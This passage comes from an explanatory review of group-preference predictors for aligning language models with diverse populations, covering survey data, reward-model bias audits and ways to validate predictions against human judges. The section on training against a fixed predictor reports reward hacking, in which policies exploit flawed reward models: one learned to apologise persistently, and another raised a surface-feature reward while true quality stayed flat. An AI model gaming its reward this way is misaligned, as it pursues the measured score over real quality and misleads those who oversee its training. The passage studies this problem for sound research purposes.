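| Men | Women | 18% less toxic, 20.9% less stereotypically biased |
| Conservatives | Liberals | 27.9% more sensitive, 27% more emotionally aware |
| Black participants | White participants | 58% more sensitive, 44% more emotionally aware |
| Aged 51 to 60 | Aged 18 to 30 | 40.6% less helpful |

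The percentages probably make the differences look larger than they are. They come from an ordinal regression, which estimates the odds of giving a higher rating, so "18% less toxic" most likely means that the odds were 18% lower. If 50% of women rated a reply as at least somewhat toxic, about 45% of men would. Odds that were 44% higher would raise a share of 50% to 59%. The groups do differ, but people within each group still disagree with one another.

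Ali and colleagues then used DPO to fine-tune seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on each group's ratings. For each comparison, they used an equal number of ratings from the two groups. Models trained on women's ratings had toxicity scores 0.035 lower than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on White instead of Black participants' ratings raised it by 0.046.

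These experiments show that differences between groups can carry over into a model's behaviour. They didn't test whether each group prefers the model trained on its own ratings, because GPT-4o-mini, rather than members of the groups, scored the results. Using one judge for all the models also assumes a single standard of toxicity and emotional awareness, although the groups disagreed about both.

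For toxicity, how the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, training on the average rating for each reply reduced it by 0.229, and training on the majority vote reduced it by only 0.158.

Not every study finds differences between groups. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people judged each scenario in a large set by choosing between two actions, one of which expressed a particular trait. All the demographic groups chose that action about equally often overall, but two groups could do so and still disagree about individual scenarios.

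### Differences that the replies never bring out

Ratings can reveal a difference between groups only if the replies differ in a way that matters to those groups. If one group wants spiritual comfort after a loss and another wants secular advice, their ratings of four secular replies will not show this difference.

Zhang and colleagues had 21 language models answer the same 60 prompts and used GPT-4o to judge which values the answers expressed. In English, all the models leaned towards secular values and individual autonomy, and the range of their answers matched only 41% of participants' preferences. When a model wrote four replies to a prompt, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time.

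This affects PRISM too. Zhang and colleagues trained models on its data with several standard methods, but none of the models reliably learned to follow preferences along these two dimensions. Small differences between groups in such data may therefore partly reflect how similar the replies were.

Asking one model for four replies at once and telling it to make them represent diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional reply from 15% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of replies.

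Pollsters write survey options to cover the main opinions, so a survey can reveal a disagreement that chatbot ratings miss. But it cannot show how much that disagreement matters to people when they judge a reply.

### How much a demographic label explains

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how much of the variation in people's ratings their personal characteristics explain. They used ten datasets in which several people had rated the same texts, and fitted a regression that separates the effect of the text from the effect of the rater's characteristics. Most of the texts were social media posts rather than chatbot replies. The table shows some of the results, with an election survey for comparison:

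| What people judged or chose | Characteristics used | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness of emails | Demographics | 1.4% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | Demographics | 2.9% |
| Sentiment of tweets | Demographics, attitudes | 3.6% |
| Social acceptability of behaviour | Demographics | 9.7% |
| Toxicity of online posts | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 10.6% |
| Vote for US president in 2012 | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 71.9% |

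The election figure is so high partly because a person's political attitudes strongly predict their vote. The fairest comparison is with the toxicity ratings, where Hu and Collier also had data on attitudes and behaviour and the figure was only 10.6%. If opinions on public issues are more like votes than toxicity ratings, a predictor trained on surveys will predict larger differences between groups than appear in their ratings of model responses.

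Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested whether a model could learn how demographics relate to ratings. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, with the kind of output layer that reward models use, to predict individual ratings in five datasets. One was the DICES data on chatbot safety, and the others covered intimacy, offensiveness, politeness and sentiment. The model received the text alone, the text with an ID number for the rater, or the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education.

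When the model had access to other ratings by the same people, demographics improved its predictions somewhat and ID numbers improved them much more. For new raters, demographics made almost no difference.

This happened because the model used demographics to recognise individuals. Its predictions improved mainly for raters whose combination of traits was unique in the test data, and did not improve consistently for raters with common combinations. A model can therefore seem to have learned a group's opinions when it has only memorised one member's ratings.

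These results support identifying a group by its known answers, as GPO does, instead of by a label. Past ratings improved the predictions of Orlikowski and colleagues' model far more than demographics did. But those ratings were of the same kind that the model had to predict, so the results do not show that answers to survey questions would help as much.

### Why group averages can differ when labels predict little

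Groups can differ reliably even when group labels barely help to predict a person's rating. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) finds significant differences between demographic groups in politeness and offensiveness data. Hu and Collier's regression explains only 1.4% and 2.9% of the variation in the same data.

Both results can be true because they answer different questions. Suppose that two equally large groups rate a reply from 1 to 5. Their averages are 2.5 and 2.8, and the ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1. The variance between the groups is 0.15² = 0.0225, since each average is 0.15 from the overall average. The variance within the groups is 1. The label therefore explains

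0.0225 / (1 + 0.0225) = 2.2%

of the variation. Knowing someone's group reduces the typical error of a prediction by only about 1%. If one picked a random person from each group, the person from the group with the higher average would give the higher rating about 58% of the time, treating the ratings as bell curves.

But averaging over many people removes most of the individual variation. With 1,000 raters in each group, the difference between the averages has a standard error of √(1/1000 + 1/1000), or about 0.045. The observed difference of 0.3 is almost seven times as large, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

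The strength of the evidence for group differences depends on the number of people rather than the number of ratings. The politeness and offensiveness ratings come from a collection of 45,000 ratings by 1,484 people, or about 30 each. A standard chi-squared test treats every rating as independent, even those from the same person, so it makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In DICES, each group's average for a single conversation comes from about 20 people. In the example above, an average from 20 people would have a standard error of 0.22, which is larger than the 0.15 difference between the group's true average and the overall average.

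A group predictor only has to estimate how a group's ratings are distributed, so it can work even if individuals' ratings are poorly predicted. But poor prediction of individuals means that the groups' distributions overlap heavily, so the pooled average will be hard to improve on. If the second group's ratings in the example are simply shifted upwards, the pooled average has an alignment score of about 0.96 for both groups, so even a perfect group predictor could add only 0.04.

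That small average difference could still matter, because it may come from a few replies that one group finds deeply offensive and the other does not, while the groups agree about everything else. Researchers should report results for individual replies as well as the average.

### Whose preferences ordinary reward models match

Two audits from 2025 examined reward models that give a reply the same score whoever the user is. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, turned OpinionQA and PRISM into multiple-choice questions and tested seven such models on them. Each model scored every option, and Yang used a softmax to turn the scores into shares to compare with each group's real shares.

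The choice of reward model affected the alignment score more than the choice of group did. For PRISM participants as a whole, the score ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across reward models. Part of this range may have nothing to do with opinions, because the softmax depends on the scale of the rewards as well as their order. In the driverless-vehicle question from earlier, the real shares were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Rewards of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 produce nearly equal shares and a Wasserstein score of 0.87. Rewards of 30, 20, 10 and 0 rank the options in the same order but give the first option almost the entire share, and the score falls to 0.67.

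Yang also ranked the groups by how well each reward model matched them. The rankings were similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67 on OpinionQA. The models came closest to people in the American South and people with less formal education, and were further from groups with more extreme political views. The reward models may share a bias, or they may tend to give every answer a nearly equal share, which would also bring them closest to the groups whose answers are most evenly spread. Ranking the groups by their distance from a uniform guess would test the second explanation.

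Yang found no evidence that prompts could steer the reward models away from their biases. This agrees with the mixed results of demographic prompts in language models, and suggests that developers can't make an ordinary reward model predict a group's ratings just by naming the group in the prompt.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, avoided the problem of scale by looking only at which of two replies got the higher reward. They took pairs of replies that PRISM participants had rated and counted how often each of nine reward models preferred the same reply as the participant. The table shows the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement, in percentage points, for six of the nine attributes they studied:

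| Attribute | Smallest gap for any reward model | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 11.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 |

Li and colleagues consider location, ethnicity and religion the most important demographic attributes. The gaps for religion are the largest but less certain, probably because some religions had few participants. One reward model's 10.1-point gap between religions was not statistically significant, while another's 8.1-point gap between locations was highly significant. The gap between the highest and lowest groups also tends to be larger when there are more groups.

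A reward model can match one group's preferences less often without favouring other groups. Members of that group may disagree more among themselves, which limits how often any single ranking can match them. They may also have asked questions for which good and bad replies were harder to tell apart.

Li and colleagues propose fine-tuning the reward model with an extra penalty that encourages it to treat replies representing different groups equally. This could stop a reward model from favouring one group's typical views. But the model would still give each reply one score for everybody, so it could not show that one group likes a reply that another dislikes.

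### Extending the predictor to full replies

Zhao and colleagues describe two ways to train GPO on ratings of full replies instead of survey options. In one, each context example is a pair of replies, labeled with the one the group preferred. The predictor learns to predict which of two new replies the group would choose. A language model then writes several replies, the predictor compares every pair, and the reply that wins the most comparisons is used as the answer for the group. This takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n replies, or 120 for 16 replies.

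In the other version, each context example is a single reply with a rating, such as one from 1 to 7, and the predictor learns to estimate the rating of a new reply. One can then choose the highest-scoring reply from several or use the estimates as rewards in PPO. Zhao and colleagues left tests of both versions on longer replies to future work.

Predicting ratings of full replies would be harder than predicting survey answers for at least two reasons. First, GPO has usually been trained on other groups' answers to the survey question it is predicting. Nobody has rated a reply that the policy has just written, so the predictor would have to predict its rating from the text alone. Second, GPO represents a text by the average of its word embeddings. In a 300-word reply, one insulting 15-word sentence would contribute only about 5% of that average, though it might determine the rating.

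Suitable training data are also scarce, because most of the datasets described above have too few ratings of each reply to show how a group's ratings are distributed. Ali and colleagues had an average of 3.1 raters per reply, with all groups combined. DICES has enough raters for a rough estimate. With its 22 Latine raters, for example, the estimated share of Latine people who would judge a reply "unsafe" would typically be off by about ten percentage points.

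#### The missing comparison

The most direct test would compare the predictions of a survey-trained model with the same groups' ratings of model replies. None of the papers from GPO to APPA makes this comparison, nor do the studies of PRISM, DICES, Community Alignment or Ali and colleagues' ratings. Yang's audit compares reward models with both survey answers and chatbot ratings, but doesn't compare the answers with the ratings.

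Zhang and colleagues' study of 15,000 people would suit this test well. It had about 3,000 participants in each of five countries, and each participant saw a third of the prompts, so roughly 1,000 people per country judged each set of four replies. The shares of people who chose each reply have the same form as GPO's survey targets and are about as precise. All of the countries except Italy are also among the 14 that Zhao and colleagues used.

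Researchers could give GPO a country's survey answers as context examples and have it predict what share of people there chose each reply. They could then check whether the predicted differences between countries match the real ones, and whether swapping in another country's survey answers makes the predictions worse. The test would cover too few countries to show how well the method works in general, but it could reveal a complete failure. Researchers could also run it separately on the balanced and one-sided replies to see whether survey opinions predict people's choices only when a reply takes a side.

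## What can go wrong when the predictor replaces the group

In both reinforcement learning studies by Srewa and colleagues, a predictor estimates the share of each group that would give each answer. The researchers use these estimates both to reward the policy and to grade it, and no member of any group judges the trained policy.

### Grading a policy against predictions

*APPA* (Srewa et al.) treats the predictor's outputs as a proxy "ground truth," so the policy's test score measures agreement with the predictor. That score is evidence about the group only to the extent that the predictor is accurate.

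The same predictor supplies the targets for training and testing, so testing on new questions does not solve this problem. Suppose the predictor regularly overstates how suspicious people in religious countries are of foreign influence. The policy can learn this mistake from the training questions and then score well by repeating it on the test questions.

Srewa and colleagues use predictions to fill gaps in the country data, but they could have graded the policy on real shares wherever a country answered. The US groups have fewer gaps, so there is less reason to grade against predictions for them.

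Neither study reports the predictor's own error. In *PluralLLM*, Srewa and colleagues do not state it either, and they tested no US groups.

The targets also contain some randomness, because the predictor receives a new set of context examples each time it scores an answer for a group. Repeating a prediction with many different draws would show how much the target varies, but it would not reveal mistakes the predictor makes whichever examples it receives.

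### How far the true score can be from the measured one

Let p be the policy's answer, t̂ the predicted shares and t the group's real shares. The triangle inequality gives

|distance(p, t) − distance(p, t̂)| ≤ distance(t̂, t)

The right-hand side is the predictor's error. Because the Wasserstein score is one minus the normalised distance, the policy's true score differs from its measured score by at most this error. The same limit applies to averages over many questions.

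Zhao and colleagues report a best score of 0.946 for GPO on US groups, an average error of 0.054. In *APPA*, Gemma scored 0.872 on the US groups with the adaptive rule and 0.860 with the average rule. If APPA's predictor were also wrong by 0.054, the true scores could be from 0.818 to 0.926 for the adaptive rule and from 0.806 to 0.914 for the average rule. The possible error is more than four times the adaptive rule's lead of 0.012.

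These ranges only illustrate the problem. GPO was tested on groups it had not been trained on, whereas APPA's predictor may have been trained on the groups it predicts, which would make it more accurate. Part of GPO's 0.054 also comes from sampling error in the surveys.

The range is wider for countries. GPO's country scores of about 0.80 imply a Jensen-Shannon distance of about 0.2 between predicted and real shares. Gemma's best country score, 0.861, is one minus the divergence, so the policy's answers were √0.139, or 0.37, away from the predictions. If we treat both distances as root-mean-square averages, the policy's distance from the real shares could be anywhere between 0.17 and 0.57, which would put its true score between 0.67 and 0.97.

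#### Whether the ranking survives

An error in the predictor can affect two policies equally or reverse their order. In this example, the group's real shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the predictor's estimate is 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2:

| Policy's answer | Score against the prediction | Score against the real shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 (same as the prediction) | 1.00 | 0.90 |
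| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 (same as the group) | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 for every option | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

The measured scores of the last two answers are both 0.10 too high, so their order is correct. But the policy that matches the group exactly gets a lower measured score than a uniform guess.

APPA's two policies started from the same model and trained on the same predictions, so much of the prediction error may cancel when the two are compared. The adaptive rule's lead is therefore unproven, but it could be real.

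Comparing the two policies' answers with each other could narrow the uncertainty without new human data. The triangle inequality implies that neither policy can truly lead by more than the average distance between their answers, so if that distance were 0.03, the true lead would be at most 0.03. This would rule out a large mistake, though it would not show which policy is better.

### Errors that hide a badly served group

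Predictors probably make groups look more alike than they are, which makes a single shared answer look better than it is. If two groups' real answers are at a normalised distance of 0.20, no shared answer can score above 1 − 0.20/2 = 0.90 for the worse-served group. If the predictor shrinks the difference to 71% of its real size, the apparent limit rises to 0.93. A policy could then get a measured worst-group score above 0.90, which no shared answer can actually achieve.

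The same error can remove the protection that APPA's adaptive weights are meant to provide. For example, a group with unusual opinions might have a true score of 0.80 while the other groups score 0.87. With accurate rewards, that group would get about twice the weight of each other group (exp(0.07/0.1) ≈ 2). If the predictor treats the group as typical, the group's measured score is also 0.87 and it gets no extra weight.

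Noise can have the opposite effect in small groups. If a group has few respondents, its context examples may be unrepresentative, and its prediction may differ from the other groups' by chance. If its score is 0.05 below the others', the group appears badly served and its weight increases by about 65%, so the policy moves towards an opinion that the group may not hold. APPA's weights depend only on past rewards, not on how many people the predictions are based on.

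Average scores can also hide a minority within a group. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group that splits 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers, and a model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The model misplaces only 10% of the group, but it predicts that nobody chooses the third answer. They recommend checking rare answers separately and reporting the number of respondents behind each result.

### What training against a fixed predictor adds

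A reward model's mistakes matter more once a policy trains on it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward over-optimisation, in which the policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while its real quality stalls and eventually falls. The survey reports this pattern across training methods and model sizes.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy began to apologise persistently, and training collapsed.

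*Better Call Reward* (2026) compared a reward designed to favour surface features, such as citations and legal jargon, with the true reward in legal reasoning. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the designed reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. This shows that the two can diverge this far, but because the researchers deliberately chose a poor reward, it doesn't show how far they usually diverge.

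A reward model can be accurate on existing data and still be over-optimised during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that the reward model must also be reliable on the responses that training will make more common. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) tested this by reversing a reward's ranking of the best responses only. The policy trained on this reward did acceptably while it stayed close to its starting model, but its win rate collapsed as it moved further away.

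#### How much optimisation the data can support

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of preference data. The researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, then used each one to choose the best of up to 8,192 responses to a prompt.

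They found that the best achievable true reward grows roughly in line with

√(min(log M, K))

M is the number of comparisons, and K is how far the policy may move from its starting model, measured by KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further brings no more real improvement and may cause harm. More data helps slowly, since a 500-fold increase, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises √(log M) by just 40%.

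This formula does not directly apply to group predictors, which learn from answer shares instead of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also tested ways of selecting or reweighting existing responses and left policy training and human preferences to future work. Their result is still a reason to be careful with groups that have supplied little data.

#### Why matching shares leaves less room for exploitation

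APPA's policy has fewer opportunities to exploit its reward than a chatbot does. The predictor receives the question and its options, but not the policy's answer, so the policy cannot find an odd answer that makes the prediction wrong. The reward also has a fixed maximum, which the policy reaches by copying the predicted shares. For a single group, a perfectly optimised policy is therefore only as inaccurate as the predictor.

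Training can still go too far. Suppose 60% of a group agree with a statement, the predictor estimates 70%, and the policy starts at 40%. As the policy moves from 40% to 60%, its measured score rises from 0.70 to 0.90 and its true score from 0.80 to 1.00. If it continues to 70%, the measured score reaches 1.00 but the true score falls to 0.90. One would need the group's real answers to know when to stop training.

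This was probably not the main problem in *APPA*. On the US groups, Gemma's answers were still an average of 0.128 away from the predictions, more than twice GPO's error of 0.054. Gemma was far from copying the predictor, partly because it had to give every group the same answer.

The risk would be greater with free text, because the policy would no longer have a fixed set of shares to copy. The predictor would have to score each response the policy wrote, so training could favor wording that raised the predicted rating without pleasing the group. The predictor's average error on old responses would not limit its error on new ones.

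### Predictions based on old opinions

An accurate predictor can become inaccurate as opinions change. For example, the Pew figures on Germany's influence in the European Union date from 2017, and the polls in OpinionQA end in 2021, so a policy trained on them today learns what people thought when they were polled.

Giving the predictor recent context examples would help only partly. The examples can show that a group has become more conservative or less trusting, but the predictor also learned typical answers to each question from its training groups. If a war changes opinion about a foreign country everywhere, the typical answers about that country will be out of date, and recent examples about taxes or religion are unlikely to reveal the change.

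If a group's views change after the predictor is frozen, the policy's test score would not reveal the change, because the predictor gives the old answers in both training and testing. Freezing the predictor is reasonable for a short experiment but not for a system in use for years.

Wu and Bodhwani treat prediction for later periods as a separate ability from prediction for new questions or new groups. One could test this ability by training the predictor on earlier surveys and comparing its estimates with the results of later surveys. Questions that pollsters repeat in the same words are best for this, because a change of topic or wording could otherwise look like a change of opinion.

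### What simulated members of a group get wrong

Some researchers use language models to play members of a group, for example to answer surveys or test products. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024), Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson compared such simulations by four language models, including GPT-4, with 3,200 people from 16 groups defined by race, gender, age or disability. They tested the models in the summer of 2023.

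The first of two main problems is *misportrayal*, in which a model asked to speak as a member of a group sounds more like an outsider imitating one. Online text rarely identifies its author's race or disability, so a model learns about a group largely from passages that name it, which outsiders may have written. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it talked about being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border.

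Wang and colleagues collected answers from members of each group and imitations by people outside it, then compared each model's answers with both, using six measures of similarity. On a question about what life is like for the group, the models' answers for people with impaired vision were significantly closer to the imitations than to the members' own answers in 18 of 24 combinations of model and measure. For non-binary people, this was true in 16 of 24. The effect did not appear in tasks such as judging whether a message was toxic, where the identity in the prompt made little difference to the models' answers.

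The second problem is *flattening*, in which the simulated members of a group are too similar. Training language models to produce likely text discourages less common answers and hides differences within a group, such as those between Black and White women. Using names associated with a group instead of a label, or making the model's output more random, reduced these problems but did not remove them.

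Group predictors largely avoid the cause of misportrayal because they learn from group members' own answers. Wang and colleagues' argument covers only models trained on ordinary online text, not models trained on data linked to its writers' identities. A predictor that outputs the share of the group that would give each answer also doesn't have to give everyone the most common one.

But those shares still don't show whether the same people hold both of two opinions. Suppose half of a group supports higher taxes and half supports more immigration. These could be the same people, or each half could support only one of the two policies. The predictor's output is the same in both cases, but half the group would fully support a proposal combining the policies in the first case, and nobody would in the second.

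A predictor could also represent the disagreement within each country well but make the countries too similar to each other, which is the flattening that Chae and colleagues measured. Researchers need to test for both kinds of flattening.

### A correct prediction does not give a group a say

Even a perfect predictor would not show whether a group had agreed to its use. People who answer a Pew survey agree to take part in a poll. They may not want their answers used to train a chatbot, and their answers about taxes or immigration don't show whether they do.

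Members of a group who have a say in a decision can do more than give their opinions. They can object to the question, propose an option that nobody listed, change their minds after hearing other people's reasons, or refuse to take part. A predictor's output is limited to the options it is given, so it cannot represent any of this unless someone else anticipates it. Even an accurate predictor therefore cannot replace the group's participation.

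Wu and Bodhwani point out that matching how often people give each answer does not show that a model has captured their reasons. One group might oppose a policy because it costs too much, and another because they consider it wrong. Both groups could give each answer equally often, but a cheaper version of the policy might satisfy only the first.

Wang and colleagues connect this to a history of outsiders speaking for marginalised groups. They give the example of autistic people, who wanted accommodation and less stigma, but whose wishes were neglected in favour of the medical treatment that relatives and carers wanted. A predictor trained on autistic people's own answers would be less likely to confuse their wishes with those of relatives and carers, but someone else would still choose the questions and decide how to use the answers.

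Predictions can also help people influence a group without benefiting it. Zhao and colleagues warn that people could use responses tailored to a group to persuade its members to act unethically.

Federated training could give groups more control if each group ran its own part of the system. An organisation could choose which data to use, inspect the rewards before sending them and withdraw if it disagreed with the result. The system would need a fair way to decide who represents a group, especially when its members disagree.

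### When asking people is impractical

The strongest argument for predictors is that reinforcement learning needs so many judgments. A policy that makes five passes over 80% of GlobalOpinionQA's 2,554 questions, as in *APPA*, produces about 10,200 answers. If 100 people in each of 14 countries rated every answer, one training run would require about 14 million ratings. That is about 60 times the number of comparisons in Community Alignment, the large dataset described earlier. Training would also have to pause before each update until people had rated the latest batch of answers.

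This argument applies mainly to free text, where each answer is new. With fixed survey questions, the target depends only on the question and the group, so researchers need to ask each group each question only once. Fourteen countries and about 2,040 training questions give about 28,600 country-question pairs, and existing surveys already cover many of them. The predictor saves the cost of surveying the rest, which could still be considerable.

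Without a predictor, a developer might use something worse than asking the group, such as a single reward model based on ratings from a few dozen contractors, or another language model's guess about the group. An imperfect predictor based on the group's own answers could be better than either.

Wang and colleagues also accept some uses of simulated participants, such as in pilot studies, research that would otherwise cost too much and work with material that could distress people. This applies particularly where simulations supplement human participants instead of replacing them. By the same reasoning, a developer could use a predictor for the thousands of judgments needed during training, then ask the group about the resulting model.

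### How to check a predictor

A sound check requires answers from actual members of the groups before training, to measure the predictor's error; after training, to find out whether the policy serves the groups better; and during use, to detect changes in opinion.

#### Hiding known answers

Before training a policy, researchers can hide some of a group's known answers, predict them and compare the predictions with the real answers. The hidden answers should follow the same pattern as the missing ones. For example, if Pew asked one set of questions only in Europe, researchers could hide every non-European country's answers to another set. Hiding random answers would make the task too easy, because the predictor could learn from similar countries' answers to the same question.

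Researchers should report the predictor's error for each group and compare it with the error of the pooled average. They should also grade the trained policy against held-out human answers, not just against the predictions. If the adaptive rule still outperforms the average rule on those answers, the predictor's error is no longer a reason to doubt that result.

#### Asking the groups again

Held-out survey answers cannot show whether people like a policy's responses. To find out, researchers need to recruit members of each group and show them responses from the policy before and after training, without revealing which is which and with the option to reject both. If the policy outputs only probabilities, researchers can instead ask new participants the survey questions and compare the share who choose each answer with the probability the policy assigns to it.

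Some checks against human ratings should happen during training. *Better Call Reward* tracked its training reward against the true reward and found that the correlation stayed near zero. A developer could make the same comparison at regular intervals with a small set of human ratings, and stop training if predicted ratings kept rising while human ratings did not.

#### Correcting predictions with a small human sample

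A small human sample can also correct the predictions. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2023, called *prediction-powered inference*. It starts with the average of many predictions and adjusts it by the average error found in a random sample of cases with real data:

corrected average = average of all predictions + average of (real value − prediction) in the sample

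Suppose a developer wants to know how well a policy matches Nigerian opinion on 2,000 questions. Predicted shares are available for all of them, and a polling company asks Nigerians a random 100. The figures are invented:

| Policy's score | Questions | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Against predictions | All 2,000 | 0.86 |
| Against predictions | The sampled 100 | 0.87 |
| Against real answers | The sampled 100 | 0.82 |

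In the sample, the predictions made the policy look better by 0.05, so the corrected average is 0.86 − 0.05 = 0.81.

The developer could ignore the predictions and use the sample's average of 0.82. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 across questions, this average has a standard error of 0.10/√100 = 0.010. The corrected average can be more precise because the predictions show whether the sampled questions were unusually easy. If the differences between real and predicted scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, its standard error is about

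√(0.05²/100 + 0.10²/2,000) = 0.0055

To get the same precision from human answers alone, the developer would need about 330 questions instead of 100.

The gain depends on how well the predictions track the real scores. If the differences between the two had a standard deviation of 0.12, the standard error would be 0.012, which is worse than ignoring the predictions. Later versions of the method avoid this by giving less weight to predictions that help little. A constant error does no harm, however large, because it can be measured from the sample.

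The correction is reliable only if the sample is random. Existing survey answers do not meet this condition for questions that a country was never asked, because pollsters did not leave those questions out at random. The developer has to ask a random selection of the missing questions. Each group also needs its own sample, since an error that averages out across countries may be large in one of them.

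Also, sampling error among respondents lowers even a perfect policy's score. Asking more people reduces this effect, and correcting the predicted shares themselves avoids it, because the share in a random sample equals the true share on average.

The same method works for free text if people rate a random sample of a policy's responses. Those ratings apply only to the policy that wrote the responses. After further training, the policy may write responses on which the predictor makes different mistakes, so the developer needs people to rate a new sample.
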